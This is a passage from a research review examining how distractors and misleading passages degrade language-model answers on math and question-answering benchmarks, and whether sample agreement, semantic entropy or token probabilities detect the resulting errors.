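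The researchers tested six models on problems of two to five steps with one to 15 distractors, using 100 problems per condition. Their main measure, step accuracy, counts a solution as correct only if every equation is right. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy also declined but stayed higher.

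Yang and colleagues describe the error rate E as roughly a power law in the number of distractors m:

E ∝ m^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent δ rose from about 0.11 on two-step problems to about 0.49 on five-step problems. At those values, doubling the number of distractors would multiply the error rate by about 1.08 on two-step problems and 1.40 on five-step problems. But the larger exponent can't describe step accuracy over the whole range, because starting from the 57% error rate with one distractor, it would give an error rate above 100% with four. The finding that distractors do more harm in longer problems doesn't depend on this fit.

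GSM-DC's published results give accuracies but don't show how answers were distributed over repeated samples. Even a full record of the answers would be hard to interpret, because the benchmark uses arithmetic modulo 5 to keep the numbers small. In the supermarket example, 4 × 4 is 16, which becomes 1. Every answer is between 0 and 4, so each problem has only four possible wrong answers. Two wrong answers chosen at random would match a quarter of the time, regardless of the distractors.

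Yang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on problems without distractors and tested it on problems with them. The model used the right quantities in 41.3% of solutions, but it also got all the arithmetic right in only 35.9% of all solutions. Training on problems with distractors shrank the gap between these figures from 5.4 points to 1.5. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from arithmetic slips in otherwise sound solutions. These slips probably vary more from sample to sample than errors in which the model uses the wrong quantity.

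### When longer reasoning leads away from the answer

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, which gives them more chances both to dismiss a distractor and to use it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a task called Misleading Math. Each prompt says that someone has two things, such as an apple and an orange, adds one to five sentences of irrelevant figures, and then asks how many things the person has, so the answer is always 2.

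In one version of the experiment, the researchers let the models reason for as long as they liked, drew five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. Claude Opus 4's fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, while OpenAI's o3 declined only slightly and stayed highly accurate.

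Gema and colleagues published accuracy at each length rank but not the distribution of answers, so their figures give only an upper limit on how often all five responses repeated the same wrong answer. R1's shortest response was right on 70% of the questions, so all five can have been wrong on at most 30%. Its longest response was 40 percentage points less accurate, so on at least 40% of the questions the shortest response was right and the longest was wrong. For Opus 4, very few questions can have had five wrong responses. As in GSM-IC, there was usually some disagreement for a sampling method to detect, although R1 could still have repeated the same wrong answer on many questions.

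One published reasoning trace shows how arbitrary the wrong answer can be. The prompt mentions a board game and a video game, along with a 13% chance that they are imported and a 61% chance relating to who gave them. It also includes a friend's view that there are probably no more than 38 games, and another view that the number is probably even. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 correctly answered 2. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it reached the answer 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages, then answered 26 because 13 × 2 is even and below 38. Many other numbers meet the same conditions, so another sample could easily have given a different one.

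Models seem more likely to repeat the same wrong answer in a variation on the task, where Gema and colleagues phrased trivial questions to look like famous puzzles. One question, modelled on the birthday paradox, describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models often recognized the puzzle and applied its standard solution. A memorized solution could lead to the same wrong answer every time, but here too the paper reports only accuracy. Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy when the researchers set the reasoning budget, apparently because the extra text made the puzzle harder to recognize.

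In a separate test, the researchers added distractor sentences from unrelated fields, including a misleading one stating that 90% of models agree with the user that the total is 4. Across all these distractors, accuracy fell by no more than about two points. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which also ranks five responses by length, found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on all its benchmarks when distractors were present.

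### Current reasoning models

The 0.3% limit comes from an old model on easy problems. Gema and colleagues reran the hardest kinds of GSM-IC problem on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Misleading newer models therefore takes a harder problem or a better distractor, and we can infer little from the 0.3% limit about how they answer when they are misled.

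Distracted models could still repeat the same wrong answer. *DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) added distractors to math problems in Bangla, a language that models have been trained on less. Its 3,685 problems average 2.7 distractors each. Some distractors give figures for other people or places, some give irrelevant properties of the objects in the problem, and some describe events that were cancelled or reversed. On one of the two source datasets, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B fell from 88.0% to 70.5%, even though its responses grew from about 2,070 tokens to 3,660. Across both datasets, the two reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, while standard models lost up to 41. The paper reports these accuracies but not how answers were distributed over repeated samples, so it doesn't show whether models repeated the same wrong answers.

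No published study appears to have measured how often a current reasoning model repeats the same wrong answer when a distractor is added to a math problem. Measuring this would only require sampling several answers to each problem with its distractor included.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) appears to show repeated errors in a related task, checking the steps of a mathematical solution. It reports that majority voting can entrench a wrong judgment. On one question about deliberately altered items, voting lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B from 76.30% to 32.04%. The paper's explanation is that voting reinforces a model's mistake when the model consistently applies the wrong rule.

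Voting alone can't account for a drop that large. When the vote gives a wrong answer, at most half of the samples can be right, or the right answer would have won. If the vote was right on 32.04% of the items, the samples' average accuracy was at most 66% (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5). The samples must therefore have been less accurate than the single answers behind the 76.30% figure, which points to some other difference between the two conditions. On a second question, accuracy fell from 54.06% to 31.11%, which voting alone could explain if the model was consistently wrong on many items. However, the task was to check a solution, not to solve a problem with a distractor in it.

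The closest measurement on reasoning models is Althoubi's collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. He drew eight samples per problem and added no distractors. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model's index was 0.509 on the competition problems of MATH-500, up from 0.379 with reasoning off. The index would be about 0.5 if one wrong answer made up 70% of the wrong samples and the rest were scattered. On problems from AIME, a harder high-school competition, the index was 0.263 for the smaller model and 0.193 for the larger one. So even without distractors, how often wrong answers agree depends heavily on the problems.

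Reasoning also reduced the variety of answers. Across MATH-500, the smaller model produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off. Codex, the model used for the GSM-IC results, wrote only short chains of thought. If longer reasoning makes errors caused by distractors less varied, as it did with these ordinary errors, today's models would repeat the same wrong answers more often than Codex did, and the varied errors in GSM-IC would not be a good basis for predicting theirs.

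## Do misleading passages produce repeated wrong answers in question answering?

When a passage states a wrong answer, the model can copy it in every sample, so misleading passages in question answering should produce the repeated wrong answers that were rare in GSM-IC.

### Fifteen samples with a false passage

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested three open models: Gemma3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B and Fanar1-9b, which specializes in Arabic. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require combining facts from several passages, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. They asked each question on its own, with a correct passage, and with a misleading passage written by GPT-4.1 mini, drawing 15 responses from each model in each condition. GPT-4.1 mini then compared every response with the reference answer.

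With correct passages, the share of right responses per question peaked near 1. The shares were more spread out without a passage and clustered near zero with misleading passages. The paper shows this as density curves and gives no count of questions, but the results clearly differ from those on GSM-IC, where the right answer almost always appeared somewhere among 20 samples. With misleading passages, the right answer often appeared in few or none of the 15 samples, so voting had little chance of recovering it.

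A share near zero means that nearly all the responses were wrong, but they could have been wrong in different ways. Fifteen different wrong answers would give a share of zero and the highest possible entropy, ln 15 (about 2.71), so semantic entropy would flag them. Some of the wrong responses may also have been refusals. The prompt told the models to say they didn't know if the sources lacked the information, and the grading instructions accepted only responses that matched the reference answer, so fifteen refusals would probably count as fifteen errors. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the wrong responses matched each other or how many were refusals.

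The design makes matching answers likely. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini for text that led to "an incorrect but seemingly correct response", so most passages presumably pointed to one particular wrong answer. The question-answering prompt, adapted from Microsoft's documentation for systems that retrieve documents, also told the models to use only facts from the sources provided, so a model that repeats a false passage 15 times is following its instructions.

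The paper's main text says that GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the original supporting passages, but the appendix says that it made up short passages, which the researchers used on questions the models had consistently answered correctly without context. If the appendix is right, the collapse is more striking, because the share of correct responses to those questions would have started near 1.

### Do the errors match the passage?

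In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) recorded which wrong answer models chose. Each of their 959 multiple-choice questions has a right answer, three wrong ones and the option "Insufficient information". A false passage supports one of the wrong answers, which they call the lure. Another passage supports the same lure with a true statement about a different year, place or entity. For a question about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, for example, the true passage could give the figure for 2016, and the false one would present it as the 2015 figure.

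The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, without extended reasoning. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly with no passage, and averages the results over the six models.

| Passage | Right answer | Lure | Insufficient information | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, about something else | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| False | 18.0% | 75.4% | 6.7% together with the next column | |

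With the true passage, the lure accounted for about 94% of the wrong answers. With the false passage, it accounted for at least 92%, even if all the remaining responses were wrong answers rather than abstentions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) suggests a baseline that spreads the wrong votes evenly over the wrong options, which would give the lure only a third of them.

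These are single greedy answers, so they don't directly measure agreement between samples. But because the models replied with one letter and no reasoning, each greedy answer was also the most probable one, and a vote over enough samples from the same prompt would select it too. Its share of the votes is unknown, since with five options the most probable letter could have any probability above 20%.

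Some of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses. On a subset of 200 questions, the researchers repeated the test with the options in three different orders and kept only the questions a model answered correctly each time. Models then chose the lure 57.9% of the time after the false passage and 17.6% after the true one. One model, OLMo-2-13B, also raised the 29.3% figure for true passages considerably. It chose the lure on 72.8% of questions, while the other five models averaged 20.6%.

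MisleadQA also helps address the concern about the instruction in Zhou and colleagues' prompt. Its main prompt didn't include instructions on how to use the passage, yet models followed the false passage three quarters of the time. When Wang, Chu and colleagues told the models to answer only from passages that applied to the question, and not to correct them with outside knowledge, they followed it 69.4% of the time. The models and format are different, but an instruction to rely on the sources doesn't seem necessary for the effect.

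Adding a second passage with the right answer made much more difference, cutting the lure rate for the false passage from 75.4% to 21.0%. Models chose the lure on 38.1% of questions when the false passage came first and on 3.9% when the correct one did. For true passages about something else, adding the correct passage reduced the rate to 0.9%. Misleading text is therefore most likely to produce a consistent error when it is the only relevant evidence in the prompt. Retrieval systems often return several documents, and results from a single false passage probably overstate the risk when one of the others contains the right answer.

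Short statements can have a similar effect on accuracy. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a counterfactual statement lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of factual relations from 79.4% to 22.4%. Adding a factual statement also lowered the accuracy of every model tested, but by less. These figures don't show whether the new errors were the same wrong answer repeated.

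### Does uncertainty rise when a passage changes the answer?

A conflict between a passage and what a model learned in training might raise the model's uncertainty even when it gives the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect in questions that a model answered correctly in more than 60% of samples without a passage but in fewer than 40% with a misleading one.

Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. They treat a high logit as evidence for a token. At each step, they take the K highest logits, a₁ to a_K, and define *epistemic uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, as

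EU = K / Σₖ (aₖ + 1)

Uncertainty decreases as the top logits increase. The score for a whole response was the average of its lowest token-level values, and using the lowest ten was the most informative.

On the questions whose answers changed from right to wrong, these scores became lower and less spread out for Qwen and especially for Gemma. For Fanar, they became less spread out, but their average moved only slightly. In an additional test on Natural Questions, the scores of a fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, stayed fairly stable. None of the four models showed a clear rise in scores that would have warned of the errors.

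This measure isn't a substitute for sampling agreement, however. In the paper's opening example, Qwen2.5-7B is asked who the president of the United States is. With no context, the highest listed logit is 30.62, for "Joe". After a false statement that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the highest is 45.28, for "Ol", the start of "Oliver". Applying the formula to the five tokens listed in each case gives an uncertainty of 0.045 without the statement and 0.033 with it, a drop of about a quarter. Yet if these five were the only options, the top token would have a probability of 98% in the first case and almost 100% in the second, so samples would agree nearly all the time in both.

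The score can change even when the probabilities don't. Adding 10 to each of the five logits in the no-context case would leave every probability, and so every sample, unchanged. But the uncertainty would fall from 0.045 to 0.031, lower than with the false statement. So lower epistemic uncertainty on the flipped questions doesn't show that their samples agreed more.

The prompts also differed in more than the false passage. The prompt without a passage asked for a short, direct answer, while the prompt with one also asked the model to cite its source and allowed up to 15 words. Citations and copied phrases may be easy to predict whatever the answer is, and averaging only the ten most certain tokens could leave out the token that determines the answer. Correct passages also lowered uncertainty, so part of the drop may come from having any passage at all.

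### Semantic entropy with and without a passage

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents and adding them to the prompt. The researchers took 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and drew ten samples per question at temperature 1, with and without documents, from two older models, Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B.

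The researchers argue that a good measure should give a higher uncertainty when documents change a right answer to a wrong one. On PopQA questions where this happened, Llama2's average semantic entropy instead fell from 4.15 to 3.55 with documents from BM25, a keyword-based search method, and from 4.19 to 3.41 with documents from Contriever, a neural search model. These values are higher than ln 10 because the researchers' version of the formula doesn't rescale the group probabilities to sum to one. The measure therefore also falls when the model assigns higher probabilities to its answer strings, even if their meanings vary as much as before.

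The study's estimate of the number of distinct meanings, based on the similarity of each pair of answers, is easier to interpret. With Contriever's documents, it fell from 2.56 to 1.41 on questions whose answers changed from right to wrong. If the similarity scores were perfect, an average of 1.41 would mean that all ten samples had the same meaning on at least 59% of those questions, since any disagreement would raise the count to two or more. The actual scores are graded, so 59% is only a rough guide, but the low average suggests that many of the wrong answers were repeated.

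Semantic entropy still detected some errors when documents were present, but a passage that changed a right answer to a wrong one often made the model look more certain. On questions that flipped from wrong to right, the estimate fell to 1.11, so the new right answers agreed with each other more than the new wrong ones did. With Contriever, semantic entropy rose on 29% of the PopQA questions that flipped from right to wrong, 36% of those from Natural Questions and 55% of those from TriviaQA. Its AUROC with these documents ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 across the three datasets.

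The scoring may exaggerate this effect, because Soudani and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference token for token. A model that answered "Old Trafford" on its own and "Old Trafford stadium" after reading a document would count as having switched from right to wrong, even though it had good reason to be certain of the second answer. They also used ordinary search results rather than passages written to mislead, so some of the changed answers may not have come from a false or misleading statement.

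They also tested deliberately irrelevant documents. On PopQA, these lowered Llama2's average semantic entropy from 4.86 to 4.37. Entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32 on questions where the answer stayed the same, so it must have fallen on questions where the answer changed. An irrelevant document could evidently both change a model's answer and make the model look more certain, though the published averages don't separate changes for the worse from changes for the better.

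*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported a similar problem before chatbots became common. Question-answering models relied mostly on retrieved passages when retrieval worked well, and their confidence scores were not sensitive to conflicts in the evidence. Training a separate calibrator to decide when to withhold an answer helped somewhat.

### A separate test of hidden-state probes

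Zhou and colleagues also trained hidden-state probes, which the abstract presents as a way to capture the changes caused by context. But the published AUROCs come from a separate test on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and math questions, with no misleading passages, so they don't show whether a probe would catch an answer copied from such a passage.

The main probe averaged the activations of several tokens, chosen partly by their epistemic uncertainty. The table compares it with average log probability and P(True).

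| Model | Signal | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar | Probe | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.833 |
| | Log probability | 0.597 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
| | P(True) | 0.530 | 0.672 | 0.635 |
| Qwen | Probe | 0.761 | 0.786 | 0.699 |
| | Log probability | 0.591 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| | P(True) | 0.537 | 0.736 | 0.664 |
| Gemma | Probe | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.786 |
| | Log probability | 0.545 | 0.806 | 0.683 |
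| | P(True) | 0.598 | 0.631 | 0.779 |

The probe had a large advantage over log probability on TruthfulQA, where models often repeat common misconceptions, but almost none on TriviaQA. Its results are also somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several ways of choosing tokens and reported the best. One baseline result is in doubt too. For Gemma on TruthfulQA, a score that combines epistemic uncertainty with a second logit-based measure has an AUROC of 0.489 in the March 2026 preprint, but Zhou and colleagues report 0.790 in the conference version. Both versions describe the result as strong, which fits the higher number, and that number would beat the probe.

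### Prompts that don't suggest an answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that, unlike false passages, contain no wrong answer to copy. They picked trivia questions that a model answered correctly under greedy decoding and in five samples at temperature 0.5. They then asked the same questions after one of two introductions.

In the first introduction, a child asks for help with "a big school project". The second, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a difficult test that they only need to pass. Alice is smarter, but Bob has to answer the questions. Neither introduction contains information about the answers, so both are closer to irrelevant context than to misleading context, but the second gives the model a reason to imitate a weaker student. The number of worked examples in the prompt also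 fell from three to one, which may have caused some of the errors.

The researchers tested versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For the six models whose counts they published, 2% to 20% of the answers they kept were now wrong, depending on the model, dataset and introduction. That is far below the 75% for false passages in MisleadQA, although the two studies chose their questions differently.

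To find out how many of these errors looked certain, Simhi and colleagues used the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples at temperature 1. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a balanced sample. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. Combining the extremes of both ranges, confident errors made up between 0.2% and 8% of the answers to questions the model had previously got right. Sampling at temperature 0.5 made more of the errors look certain.

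In one example, a Llama model repeated the same error in every sample. It could correctly answer that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, but after the child's introduction it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98. The semantic entropy was practically zero, so all ten samples had the same meaning. Other wrong answers that passed the threshold may not have had the same meaning in every sample, because passing means only that an answer looked about as certain as a typical right one.

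Some of the confident "errors" also look correct. In one of the paper's six examples, the question is what we call the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but the model's answer, "species richness", is the standard term. In another, the question is who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the model's answer is Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake. The researchers removed synonyms and near matches, but not alternatives like these. Such cases probably inflate the share of confident errors, because high confidence is reasonable when the answer is correct.

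The study also tested several uncertainty measures as filters. The one based on counting distinct answers among the samples let through more wrong answers than token probability or ordinary entropy did. In the published version, Simhi and colleagues add a probe-based method that handled confident errors better than the existing methods they tested.

The researchers also checked whether the confident errors were just noise by comparing which questions had them under each of the two introductions. When confidence was measured by semantic entropy, 7% to 27% of the questions with a confident error under at least one introduction had one under both, compared with 3% to 11% for random sets of wrong answers. Some questions were therefore especially prone to confident errors, but most of these errors appeared under only one introduction.

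## Do token probabilities register a distractor?

Token probabilities require no extra computation because a model already produces them for every response, whereas measuring agreement requires several responses. They might also contain information that agreement lacks, because a model could repeat a distractor's wrong answer in every sample and still assign it a lower probability than it assigns to answers it has learned well. How likely this is depends on whether the model answers directly or reasons first.

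### One-word answers

For one-word answers sampled at temperature 1, agreement converges on the answer's probability as the number of samples grows, so token probabilities miss the same errors that agreement does. In the earlier example about Jessica's age, the concentrated shift gives the wrong answer, 4, a probability of 0.90, the same as the right answer has on the clean prompt.

Token probabilities can reveal smaller changes than a handful of samples can. If a distractor lowered the top answer's probability from 0.999 to 0.93, ten samples would still all agree about 48% of the time, and only the probability would show the drop. Sampling at a low temperature hides even more. At temperature 0.5, the answer 4 would appear in about 99% of samples instead of 90%. So token probabilities could catch some errors that a small sample misses, if the distractor leaves some probability on other answers.

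In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) reports results that seem to contradict this close relation. The study covered models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on five benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in over 90% of model-benchmark pairs, for right and wrong answers alike, while semantic entropy over five samples was often much higher. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D with a token entropy of 0.000, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits.

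Those two measurements can't come from the same distribution. According to the paper, every token in these short answers had a probability above 0.999. Mudgal sampled at temperature 0.7, which would raise D's probability further, and used top-p sampling with a limit of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach 95%. D alone exceeds that limit, so all five samples should have been D. Even at temperature 1 with no limit, the chance of drawing three letters other than D in five tries would be about one in a hundred million.

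The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy, but response length may help explain it. The method based on semantic entropy typically used about 640 tokens per question, equal to five responses at the maximum length of 128, while the single responses used between 2 and 120. The samples may therefore have contained extra text before the answer, and differences in that text may have caused the answer letters to vary.

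There are other reasons for caution. The Qwen and Llama models scored between 0% and 8% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%. The software probably failed to recognize many of their answers. Each result also comes from only 20 to 50 questions, and the same SmolLM2 model, with no method applied, scored 70% on WinoGrande in one comparison and 40% in another.

Mudgal used semantic entropy to decide which questions to pass to a larger model, and the reported gains of up to 50 percentage points depend heavily on that larger model. SmolLM2-360M gained 26 points on average when paired with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, but only 3 points with a larger SmolLM2. Semantic entropy did not help Gemma3-1B, because the model consistently gave the same wrong answers. The study is weak evidence that semantic entropy beats token entropy on one-word answers, and Mudgal added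 no distractors.

### Answers after written reasoning

If the model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning it might write:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

Sampling estimates an answer's total probability across all reasoning chains. Wang and colleagues call self-consistency a "sample-and-marginalize" procedure, where marginalizing means summing over the chains that lead to each answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) likewise treats uncertainty about the answer, after combining the possible chains, as the uncertainty that matters for reasoning models. The probability of the answer token in one response is only the last factor, P(answer | reasoning), for one chain. That factor is close to 1 once the model has written "so Jessica is 4 years old".

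Suppose every chain in the Jessica example assigns a token probability of 0.99 to its own final answer. Agreement among chains is about 0.90 both on the clean prompt and after the concentrated shift, so neither agreement nor token probability separates the two cases. After the scattered shift, agreement drops to about 0.40 while the token probability stays at 0.99. Written reasoning can therefore keep the final token's probability high on scattered errors that sampling would detect, without making concentrated errors any easier to detect from that probability.

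*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on over 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered each question twice, once with only a letter and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter for every model, and raised it more when the letter was wrong. That difference may be partly because wrong answers started at lower probabilities and had more room to rise.

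A second comparison avoids this problem by using only questions on which a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning. Accuracy is then identical in both conditions, so any change in calibration must come from the probabilities. The expected calibration error rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. The probabilities still contained some information. In one example, a model reasoned to a wrong option and gave it 94%, compared with over 99% when the reasoning was correct.

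Calibration can worsen without changing how answers rank by probability, so the more important test is whether wrong answers still get lower probabilities than right ones. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images, using the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a benchmark of visual math problems.

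| Version of the model | Accuracy | Ranking by answer probability | Ranking by agreement over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

Answer probability was a better signal than agreement for direct answers. For the version trained to reason, answer probability was close to useless, while agreement had become much better. On a pet-breed identification task, however, reasoning made both signals worse.

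To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 responses to another set of image questions, masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning, and recomputed the answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model scored without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This suggests that the final probability is high mainly because the reasoning has already stated the answer. If a distractor has led the reasoning to a wrong answer, that answer's probability should rise in the same way.

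### Uncertainty during the reasoning

The tokens before the answer may be more informative, because a model that is uncertain whether a sentence is relevant might spread probability over more tokens while discussing it. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that in math and logic problems, the pattern of token uncertainty over a whole response strongly predicts whether the answer is correct.

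Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, propose that token probabilities can reveal errors that agreement between samples misses. They computed entropy and similar measures over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of a response and trained a classifier to predict wrong answers. In 14 of 23 model-dataset combinations, measures from an early part of the response predicted errors better than measures from the full response. They call the failures in these cases "committed" because the model settles on a wrong path early, and argue that it would then repeat the same wrong answer across samples.

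The classifier was compared with agreement over 15 samples for three models on 198 graduate-level science questions. PR-AUC, the measure used, is higher when a score flags wrong answers without flagging many right ones. The token signals scored about 0.42 and agreement about 0.78. Adding token signals to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, which is small enough to be due to chance.

These results fit the theory poorly. Under the theory, agreement should do badly in the committed case, and token signals should help most there. But agreement was far ahead for all three models, including Gemma4-31B, the only one with committed failures on these questions. Gemma4-31B also gained the least from adding token signals. The prompts contained no distractors, so the effect could still be stronger when something in the prompt causes the early commitment.

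### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (January 2026) measured token entropy with distractors present. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets. Three datasets pair questions with retrieved documents, three test reasoning (including AIME 2025 for math), three test for social bias and for signs of self-awareness or a survival instinct, and two test tool use in customer service for shops and airlines.

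The researchers ran each question without a distractor and with three kinds of distractor: random documents, random chat histories between other users and a chatbot, and "hard negatives", which look relevant to the question but don't help answer it. For the document datasets, the hard negatives came from the original benchmarks. For most of the other datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote them, and a filter removed any that changed the right answer or gave it away.

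The table shows how far each model's average score fell, as a percentage of its score without distractors.

| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% |
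| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |

The paper's text describes drops of about 9% to nearly 80%, but the smallest drop in its results is 7.6%. The 80.6% figure is also misleading because the averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can drag down. This model's score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. With an ordinary mean, its overall drop would be about 45%.

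Hard negatives lowered some models' math scores much less. On AIME 2025, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 87.7% to 83.2% and gpt-oss-120b from 93.0% to 90.0%, although DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 76.0% to 41.4%. Gemini-2.5-Pro's largest losses were on questions with documents and on the shop tasks. On Musique, whose questions require combining several documents, its score dropped from 87.3% to 37.4%.

The scoring rules make the Musique result more striking. For benchmarks that normally report accuracy, the researchers instead used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, with k set to 8 if the benchmark didn't specify it. If that rule applied to Musique, all eight attempts were wrong on about 63% of the questions with hard negatives, up from about 13% without them, and voting couldn't have recovered the right answer to those questions. In GSM-IC, by contrast, the right answer was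 almost always among the 20 samples. The eight wrong attempts on a Musique question may still have differed from one another, but the paper doesn't report whether they did.

For the entropy test, the researchers gave models zero to ten distractors (hard negatives) per question. They computed each token's entropy from its ten most probable candidates and based each response's score on its ten highest-entropy tokens. This score rose steadily as they added distractors. Token probabilities therefore register distractors in some sense, and the paper concludes that distractors lower confidence.

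In a separate analysis, they measured how much attention Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave to distractor tokens while answering the Misleading Math questions of Gema and colleagues. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model gave distractor tokens much more attention in wrong responses than in right ones. This doesn't show that the attention caused the errors because, as they acknowledge, a model may also attend to a sentence in order to dismiss it. Using attention as a warning signal would also require knowing in advance which tokens belong to the distractor.

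### How entropy can rise while uncertainty falls

Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that uncertainty generally fell or stayed flat when a misleading passage changed a right answer to a wrong one. The two results are compatible because the studies differ in several ways.

Their distractors differ. Most of NoisyBench's hard negatives suggest no particular wrong answer, so the model has to work out whether they matter, while a false passage gives the model an answer to copy. The responses also differ. NoisyBench used models that reason at length, which leaves many points where the model can be uncertain about the next token, while the models reading false passages wrote at most 15 words or so.

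NoisyBench's entropy score uses the ten most uncertain tokens in a response, while the score for misleading passages averages the least uncertain ones. Both scores could be accurate for the same response if the model is uncertain whether a document is relevant but then copies the document's answer with near certainty. The second score is also computed from raw logits, which can change even when the probabilities don't.

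The last difference matters most for error detection. NoisyBench averages over all questions, while Zhou and colleagues looked only at those that flipped from right to wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, each with an entropy of 1.0. A distractor then raises entropy to 1.3 on the 80 questions the model still gets right and lowers it to 0.6 on the 20 it now gets wrong. Average entropy rises to 1.16, even though the model appears more certain of every wrong answer than of any right one. Soudani and colleagues' results for irrelevant documents imply a similar split.

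A higher average entropy therefore doesn't show that entropy can distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Showing that would require comparing the entropy of right and wrong answers given the same number of distractors, for instance with AUROC, and *Lost in the Noise* doesn't report this comparison. The rise might still serve as a warning that the context is noisy. But if entropy rises on right and wrong answers alike, a threshold set on clean prompts will flag more of both.

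Longer responses could also explain some of the rise. The ten most uncertain tokens are the top 0.5% of a 2,000-token response but the top 0.25% of a 4,000-token one, so the score increases with length even if the model is no less certain overall. *Lost in the Noise* also reports that models reason for longer when a distractor is more similar to the question.

DeepConf, a method for discarding bad chains of reasoning, averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each chain by its lowest average. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) found that this score mostly measured chain length in 8,000 chains from a small reasoning model. On competition math problems, the score's AUROC for telling right chains from wrong ones on the same problem was 0.585, compared with 0.715 for preferring shorter chains. After Mallappa statistically removed the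 effect of length, the score's AUROC was 0.486, no better than guessing.

It is unclear whether response length explains NoisyBench's result. The similarity finding is about how closely a distractor resembles the question, not the number of distractors, and longer distractors did not lead to longer responses. Comparing entropy between responses of equal length would settle this.

### Raw logits when every sample agrees

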